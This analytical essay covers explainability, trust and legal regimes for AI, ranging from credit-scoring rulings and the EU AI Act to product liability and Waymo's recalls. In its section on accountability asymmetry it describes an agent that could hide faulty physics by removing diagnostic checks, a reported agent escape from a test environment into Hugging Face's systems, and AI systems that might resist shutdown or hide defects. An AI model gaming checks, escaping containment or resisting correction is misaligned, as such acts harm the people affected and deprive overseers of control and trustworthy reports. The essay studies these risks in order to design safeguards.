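Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability fosters trust only if an explanation helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads people to monitor the system less. They argue that explanations rarely meet both conditions for a doctor who uses a diagnostic program. Test results are more direct evidence of the program's accuracy, and a doctor who reads an explanation to check an output is monitoring the program rather than trusting it.

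If developers used explanations to find and fix faults before releasing a program, that seems a good reason to trust it. Ferrario and Loi reply that the improved program's test results justify the trust, so the explanations are no longer needed. This assumes that the tests would have revealed the faults, but they might not if a network had learned to recognise one hospital's scanner and every test scan came from that hospital.

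They reach a different conclusion about the patient, who has to trust the doctor and the program together. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the program calls it cancer. She hesitates to overrule the program because it is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience. An explanation then highlights pixels far from the mole, so she follows her own judgement. Patients have more reason to trust her use of AI because she doesn't trust it completely.

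The argument depends on doctors catching more errors when they have explanations, but the experiments on overseers found that people often don't. Ferrario and Loi treat explainability as a substitute for evidence about how well doctor and program work together, because such evidence is hard to collect and hospitals are unlikely to publish it. A hospital could collect some of this evidence by planting known errors among its cases. Without it, patients can't tell whether the explanations help their doctor or merely reassure her.

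### Reasons the public can understand

Public explanations may also make decisions worse. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen develops a criticism by O'Neill, who argued that people who know that everything they write will become public tend to shade the truth. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that they may also change what they do:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
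2. Non-experts can't understand many of the reasons on which experts act.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can understand.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The second step does not depend on the public being stupid. Everyone is a layperson about most things, as a nuclear scientist is about medicine. Experts also find some of their reasons hard to put into words, such as a paediatrician's sense that a baby needs attention at once.

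Nguyen distinguishes three effects, using the example of the National Endowment for the Arts. Congress criticised this American agency for funding plays with poor box-office returns. Under deception, the agency would choose plays for their artistic merit and invent other reasons for the public. Under limitation, it would consider only plays likely to sell enough tickets and pick the best of those. Under guidance, it would simply look for plays that sell.

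A bank that had to give reasons that sounded sensible to everyone might avoid a good predictor of repayment because it was hard to explain. Lending decisions would probably lose little accuracy as a result, given Rudin's evidence that interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. The loss could be larger for medical images, where nobody can put into words what a network detects.

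The same argument counts against replacing explanations with simple measures of reliability. Nguyen discusses an American government report that rates countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will convict fewer traffickers, so its rating may fall. Similarly, if a regulator judged diagnostic programs by one published accuracy figure, developers could improve it by concentrating on common, easy cases.

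Experts could instead explain themselves to other experts, such as auditors, who can follow better reasons than the public can. This reduces the distortion, but the public has to trust the auditors. Explaining themselves to experts may also avoid a danger that Moore (2018) takes from the philosopher Stephen John. People often have a false picture of how science works, so when they see ordinary scientific practice, they may wrongly conclude that the scientists have broken the rules.

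Nguyen would keep public transparency because it exposes corruption and bias. Such surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and the people watching are careful. It is easier to justify for a profitable lender than for a paediatrician, and a loan applicant has good reason to want more than the lender's assurances.

### LoBOX

Herrera and Calderón try to combine explanation with institutional trust in a framework called LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity and eXplainability"). They distinguish accidental opacity, which comes from poor design, missing documents or secrecy, from opacity "per se", which comes from a model's complexity and remains even for experts. Under LoBOX, an organisation should reduce the first, set bounds on the second, and rely on institutions for what people still can't understand.

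| Stage | What it deals with | What it might require of a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce | Accidental opacity | Clear grounds in refusal letters, and documents on the model's inputs and limits |
| Bound | Opacity that remains for experts | Regular checks with SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals, and written limits on the model's use |
| Delegate | Trust where understanding runs out | Outside audits, human review and a way to contest decisions |

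At every stage, developers and auditors receive technical explanations for finding faults, and the people affected receive plain ones that help them challenge a decision. Complaints, audits and failures can send a system back to an earlier stage. For example, the bank returns to the first stage to rewrite its letters if customers can't understand them, and to the second to tighten the limits if an audit finds a new bias.

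In one of their examples, a group of banks uses a deep learning model for loans. The explanations vary widely between similar applicants, and the model refuses a disproportionate share of marginalised applicants, which no one can trace to a single reason. The regulator then requires the banks to publish differences in approval rates, submit to a review board, undergo regular audits and get the model recertified before updating it. Applicants can take a refusal to an ombudsperson. If problems persist, the banks have to retrain or redesign the model.

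The first stage is the most immediately useful because it stops organisations from using a model's complexity as an excuse. Herrera and Calderón describe a welfare agency that refused applicants without giving reasons. The causes were unclear language, missing documents and the lack of an appeal process, all of which the agency could fix without understanding its algorithm better.

The second stage is weaker because it relies on SHAP and LIME, which can mislead, to check models that nobody understands. LoBOX also sets no threshold at which opacity becomes unacceptable. In the loan example, the banks may keep using a model while the regulator audits it, even though it treats marginalised applicants worse for reasons nobody can trace. Someone who thinks high-stakes refusals require reasons would suspend the model before auditing it. Despite its title, the paper shows at most that opacity is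 sometimes tolerable, not that it is desirable.

Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that the framework is conceptual and that trust in institutions varies between countries. Where people have good grounds to distrust the authorities, delegating trust to them would be a mistake. An institution has to earn the trust that people place in it at the third stage. This applies even in countries with courts, an ombudsman and a tribunal, such as Australia, where Robodebt happened.

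### Systems that bear no consequences

Even good institutions may not support trust in machines as they support trust in people. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, starts from the reasons people trust human operators. Passengers trust a pilot partly because of the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents. The pilot also knows, when she decides what to do, that she may lose her authority if she misuses it. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose, so when it does harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

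An agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which would hide that the physics was wrong. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could damage her reputation. The agent may predict the effects of the change just as well, but predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. Training may make the agent less likely to take the shortcut, and engineers can modify the agent afterwards. DeBardeleben accepts that both are valuable but denies that either deters the agent the way the prospect of a penalty deters a person.

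One reply is that the law holds an autopilot's maker and operator responsible, and nobody expects the autopilot itself to fear punishment. DeBardeleben agrees that organisations should be liable, but points out that liability affects an agent's action only through what the organisation did beforehand. If future systems care about staying in operation, penalties might deter them, but they would also have a reason to resist shutdown or hide their defects.

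DeBardeleben's main example is a July 2026 incident in which an agent escaped its test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. On the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal, so DeBardeleben attributes the failure to how people had set up and contained the test.

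Punishment can deter human operators but not machines, though deterrence is only part of why people trust human operators. They also look for competence and a good record, which a machine can have. Fear of punishment can also make people less trustworthy, as when an operator hides a mistake to keep her job. An agent without a career lacks that motive. Deterrence is most valuable in situations nobody foresaw, because a person who knows she must answer for the result has a reason to be careful even where no rule applies. An agent's training may not carry over to such situations.

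DeBardeleben concludes that trust has to come from safeguards around an agent, which should limit its authority, make its actions visible and reversible, and have something other than the agent review them. How strict the safeguards need to be depends on what the agent can change. A program that only summarises logs needs little supervision, while one that can alter a simulation and submit the job needs much more.

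People have less reason to trust an agent's explanations than a scientist's. A scientist who gives a false reason for loosening a simulation's tolerance risks her reputation if colleagues find out, which is part of why they usually take her word. An agent risks nothing by giving a plausible but wrong reason, so a reviewer has to check its explanation against the simulation's diagnostic results.

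## What the law asks for: explanations, records, testing and liability

A reviewer needs access to diagnostic results to check an agent's explanation against them. Laws determine who gets this evidence and who must test a system, keep records, give reasons or pay for harm. European law gives people who are refused a loan a right to an explanation. European, British and American law deal with driverless cars hitting pedestrians mainly through tests, records, compensation and recalls.

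### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that programs make without human involvement. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A bank may still automate this decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant give her point of view, contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene.

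Articles 13 to 15 also entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision itself, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding.

Scholars disagreed about what this meant. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not, because legislators had left that right out of the binding articles. On their reading, the bank could describe the "logic involved" in general terms before anyone applied, and send every applicant the same leaflet. Selbst and Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision, and a general leaflet would rarely do that.

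The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide whether a credit score is itself an automated decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighed her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in 2023 that a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have owed her this information, and the bank did not have it.

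In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court turned to the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

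An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had, so CK went to court again. An expert for that court proposed giving her the formula, the value it attached to each fact about her, and a list of the scores it had produced in the six months before and after hers. The list would let her check whether the explanation was true.

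The European court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must explain in plain terms the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data, however complex the system is. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency objects that the answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see.

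This largely settles the scholars' dispute in favour of a right to explanation, at least for significant decisions that nobody reviews. It doesn't ban opaque networks. A bank could probably comply by rerunning a refused application with the late payment deleted and reporting the result. Sending out SHAP shares would be riskier, since these may not describe what the network "actually applied".

The right is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. The court did not require the agency to give CK the means to test its explanation herself. A regulator or judge can test it, but only if somebody brings a case. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the European one, and few people would persist that long over €10 a month.

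American credit law reaches a similar result without mentioning automation. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, and it cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The same duty applies when a loan officer decides by hand, so the rule avoids the double standard that London and others complain about.

### Duties under the AI Act

The GDPR's rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the applicant may lose her right if an officer reviews the program's recommendation before refusing her. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that seriously affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The person can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and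 the main elements of the decision. This resembles Buijsman's proposal that institutions should be able to explain their final decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems concern other safeguards:

- **Logging:** the system must record events automatically, and its provider and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
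- **Oversight:** the design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The organisation must assign competent people to do this.
- **Incident reporting:** the provider must report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. It must also investigate and take corrective action. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory lending might count.

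The law relies on human oversight more than the evidence supports. The Act requires designers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on a system too much, but it does not require a bank to measure how many wrong outputs its officers catch. A bank could comply with a training course and a screen showing which factors influenced each output, although the experiments on overseers suggest that this may achieve little. The logs are more dependable, but six months is a short time to keep them when someone may learn only later that a program may have treated her unfairly.

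The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for systems such as loan programs will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

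Article 86 and the duty to report incidents are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But both provisions apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A bank that received a request under Article 86 in December 2026 could therefore argue that the right did not yet apply to any system.

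Older systems may remain exempt for longer. A network that the bank puts into service before 2 December 2027 will fall under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. This gives a bank a reason to introduce its network early and change it as little as possible, even if customers would benefit from a better one. While the network remained exempt, the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR.

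Driverless cars are mostly outside these rules. The Act leaves them to the EU's law on vehicle approval, but requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

### Compensation when nobody can prove the fault

Molly's family would need compensation more than an explanation of one output. To get it under product liability law, a victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult if the evidence lies in a neural network that even its makers cannot interpret. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and holds manufacturers liable without fault. It leaves the burden of proof on the victim but makes it lighter:

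1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as sensor logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
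4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family has to show only that a defect, or its connection with the collision, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's preamble adds that victims need not explain an AI system's characteristics, or how those characteristics make the case hard to prove. It also holds manufacturers responsible for harm caused by a product's unexpected behaviour if they designed the product to be able to develop such behaviour. This rules out the excuse that Matthias gave the maker of the learning lift as a defence against paying compensation, but it doesn't settle whether the maker deserves blame.

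The fourth step still requires the family to show that a defect was likely, however complex the car is. If Molly was visible for several seconds on a dry, well-lit road and the car never braked, a court might well find a defect likely. If she stepped out from behind a van half a second before the impact, the car's complexity would not help her family, because a car with no defect might have hit her too.

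The directive does not entitle the loan applicant to compensation, because a refused loan causes only financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. She could claim compensation under the GDPR only if the bank had broken that law, so she could not claim for a refusal that was lawful but mistaken.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of them had published draft bills by June. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new rules to lead to more claims. A directive does not generally bind private companies until a country has adopted it, so victims in countries that adopt it late may have to wait for its protections. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market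 after 9 December. A car already on sale remains under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosure or complexity.

### Naming the responsible company in advance

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before anyone gets hurt. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Each car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the car up to that standard. If the car can travel without anyone in charge of it, as the one that hit Molly did, it also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for running it.

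This reduces the problem of many hands, because investigators don't have to start by working out which firm should be held responsible. The company must have enough money and competence to meet its duties. It commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds what they need, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Regulators can fine it, restrict its authorisation or require it to make amends.

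The person in the driving seat gets immunity from most driving offences arising from how the car drives itself. That would prevent some of the unfairness Elish describes in her account of moral crumple zones. But it would not have protected someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position, because she was supervising a test car that still needed watching.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured self-driving car causes a collision while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Molly's family would have to show that the car caused the collision, but not that its software was defective. The insurer and the manufacturer could argue about the software after the family had been paid.

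The 2024 Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find ways to reduce risk, without assigning blame. Companies and engineers may speak more openly to them than to a prosecutor. The scheme is largely untested. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in operation only in the second half of 2027.

### Crash reports and recorders

The United States has no federal system for approving driving software before companies use it. Instead, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes and to recall vehicles with safety defects. In January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo informed the agency the same day and filed the required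 report five days later. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) both opened investigations.

Investigators depend on what the car has recorded. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to have event data recorders, which store data such as speed and braking for the seconds around a crash. Investigators could use this data to establish that the car braked too late for Molly, but not whether the software had classified her as a pedestrian. The detailed timeline of the Tempe crash came from Uber's own logs, which contained the software's successive classifications of Elaine Herzberg. If lawmakers want investigators to learn that much from every crash, they have to require companies to keep such logs.

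### Waymo's recalls

A recall requires a company to describe a defect and its remedy, but not to explain how a network reached an output. Waymo's five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 show how much a company can achieve with and without finding a cause.

| Date of decision or filing | Vehicles | What the cars did | Cause that Waymo gave | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then drove on too soon | A new method of prediction made the software conclude that it was in the bus's way | Software update, finished before the recall |
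| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | None | Limits on where and when the cars drive, pending a final remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | The software put other hazards first "and/or" did not recognise the zone | Software update, finished on 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances" | No freeway driving, pending a final remedy |
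| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | In one collision, something had temporarily hidden the officer | Software update, finished on 6 November |

The flood recall shows that a company can prevent harm without an explanation of the failure. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it could not drive through, slowed down and went in anyway, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads likely to flood. It did not need to know why the software had failed to stop the car. Because Waymo owned every car, it could change the whole fleet at once.

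Restrictions of this kind do not fix the fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in April in which its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then resumed it after making operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the causes, and resumed it on 25 June with new software.

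The causes Waymo reported need different repairs. A car needs better perception if it doesn't recognise the cones, and different priorities if it recognises them but ranks another hazard as more urgent. Waymo's update was meant to improve both. But because its report joins the causes with "and/or", an outsider could not tell how many incidents each one produced, or judge whether the update dealt with the main one.

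Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of the "imminent hazard" to the public. In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but that the company was still working on a remedy.

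Waymo had quite a good explanation of the fault behind its school-bus recall, which makes it less certain that the company needed a better one. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because their software classified them as blocking it. Engineers identified this behaviour in October and had updated every car by 17 November.

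A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents and plans to recommend ways to prevent more. Waymo has replied that it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

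The explanation may have been correct but incomplete, and another fault may have caused the later incidents. The update may also have failed to fix the fault it was written for, or schools may have recorded more incidents because they had started looking for them. NHTSA intends to find out. A convincing explanation of one fault did not show that the cars would now stop for school buses. Only their record after the update could show that, ideally measured as incidents per school bus encountered, because a growing fleet meets more buses.

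### Limits on software agents

Self-driving cars have licences, recorders and recalls because governments spent a century regulating ordinary cars, but software agents have no such history. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

The framework advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents, limit in advance which tools and data they can use, test them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. People should remain accountable and approve significant actions at set checkpoints. Users should know what an agent can do and what they are still responsible for. A list of permitted websites and actions, for example, could have stopped the Anthropic model from submitting a tip to the Philadelphia police, regardless of why the model wrote it.

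This approach relies more on controlling what an agent can do than on explaining why it does it, so it suits systems whose outputs nobody can trace. Its weak point is the checkpoint, which can become the ritual review that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. Checkpoints work best when they are few and concern irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions. The framework provides no penalty or compensation of its own, so anyone an agent harms has to rely on other laws.

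### The two cases compared

Under the GDPR, the applicant who was in hospital the week her payment was late can ask the bank to explain its refusal, and the bank normally has a month to reply. Once she learns that the late payment decided the matter, she can send proof of her hospital stay and ask for a person to review the refusal. The explanation helps her, as defenders of explainability hope, but only because the law also gives her a right to contest the decision. The GDPR does not guarantee that the reviewer will reverse the refusal.

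The GDPR is poorly suited to Molly's family because they have no decision to contest. In the EU, the family could sue under the new directive if the car is recent enough. In Britain, under the new scheme, an insurer would pay and an inspector might investigate. In the United States, the operator would report the collision within days and might have to recall its fleet. But the family would have to sue under state law, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

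| Instrument | Which case it covers | Preventing harm | Correcting a single decision | Compensating victims | Learning from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Loan | Indirectly | Yes | Only if someone broke its rules | Little |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Loan | Yes, through testing and oversight | Partly, through an explanation | No | Yes, through logs and incident reports |
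| EU Product Liability Directive | Collision | Indirectly, through the threat of claims | No | Yes | Partly, through disclosure in court |
| British acts of 2018 and 2024, once in operation | Collision | Yes, through authorisation | No | Yes, through insurers | Yes, through inspectors |
| Crash reports, recorders and recalls | Collision | Yes, through restrictions and repairs | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | Loan, if the bank uses an agent | Yes, through limits on the agent | Partly, through approval beforehand | No | Partly, through monitoring |

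Only the GDPR and the AI Act give the affected person a right to an explanation, and they are also the main laws for correcting a decision about her. The law thus roughly follows Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy. The rules for the other tasks mostly work without explanations of individual outputs.

The table also shows that the applicant has few protections besides her explanation, while the pedestrian has several. Nobody has to report a wrongly refused loan within five days, and no insurer pays for it. If the bank's explanation is false, or she does not understand it, she has little else to rely on. Regulators could narrow the difference by requiring lenders to review a random sample of refusals and report how many they overturn, which would reveal mistakes even when applicants don't complain.

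### When the body with the duty lacks the evidence

A serious objection to all these rules is that the organisation with the legal duty often lacks the technical evidence to fulfil it. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. If the bank bought its network from a software firm, it may have the applicant's file and her score, but not the training data, the test results or the right to inspect the model. It would then have to pass on whatever explanation the vendor's software produced, without being able to check it.

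The objection applies to more than explanations. An overseer cannot understand a system's limits if the provider hasn't measured them, and a provider cannot report incidents that its users never mention. The AI Act tries to address both problems by requiring providers to supply instructions and performance information, and users to tell providers about serious incidents. A small bank's contract with a large provider will still partly determine how much information the bank gets.

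Public bodies face the same difficulty. Under the *Digital Omnibus*, an authority that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating biased lending, requests a system's documents through the authority that supervises the market. If necessary, the supervisor must obtain them from the provider or user "without undue delay". This spares companies duplicate requests, but it makes the equality body dependent on an office with other priorities.

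Courts and legislators have sometimes moved the duty to whoever has the evidence, as the European court did when it treated SCHUFA's score as a decision. They have also made the organisation with the duty bear the consequences of missing evidence. Britain refuses authorisation to a company that cannot meet its obligations, and the Product Liability Directive allows a court to presume a defect when a manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence it is required to. A similar rule for lending would let an applicant get a new decision whenever the bank could not explain the old one. Banks would then have a reason to demand better information from vendors before buying a network.

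Waymo is an unusually easy case because it develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service. It says in its recall reports that it could identify the affected vehicles because it owned them all. Even so, its regulators needed to investigate why incidents had continued after an update. When different firms make the software, build the car and operate it, each may have only part of the evidence.

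### Paying for harm without repairing its cause

Liability rules that don't require an explanation can get victims compensated quickly, but they may let a company keep paying for the same fault instead of repairing it. Suppose a fault in a carmaker's software causes two injuries a year, each costing €1.5 million in compensation, and finding and repairing it would cost €10 million. If the company expects to use the software for another five years, it faces €15 million in claims, so repairing the fault saves money. But if it plans to replace the software in two years, it faces only €6 million in claims, and paying the victims is cheaper.

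People can also claim compensation only when they suffer a loss that the law recognises. None of Waymo's closed-lane incidents injured anyone, so a system that relied on compensation alone would have given the company little reason to act. Reports and recalls can deal with a hazard before it harms anyone. Compensation works even less well for mistaken loan refusals, which do cause losses, because most of the people affected never find out that the refusal was a mistake.

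A liability rule can encourage companies to find causes without ordering them to. A manufacturer facing a presumption of defect can rebut it by showing that something else caused the collision, such as another driver who forced its car off course. This requires good logs and often an account of how the car's software responded. An insurer that has paid a victim also has a reason to find the cause, because the manufacturer may have to repay it. The victim's family does not have to explain the network, because the rule gives that incentive to the manufacturer and the insurer, which have money and engineers.

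The incentive is weaker when restricting a system costs less than repairing it. As long as Waymo's cars stay off the freeways, they cannot enter closed freeway lanes, even if the cause remains unknown. That protects construction workers, but passengers lose a service. If Waymo is right that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, some passengers will also be less safe in the cars they use instead.

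A regulator deciding when to let the cars back could ask for an explanation of the fault, or for a long series of error-free test drives past closed lanes. The explanation would help testers choose the situations most likely to expose the fault, and the drives would show whether the repair had worked. California has good reason to ask for both after the school-bus update.
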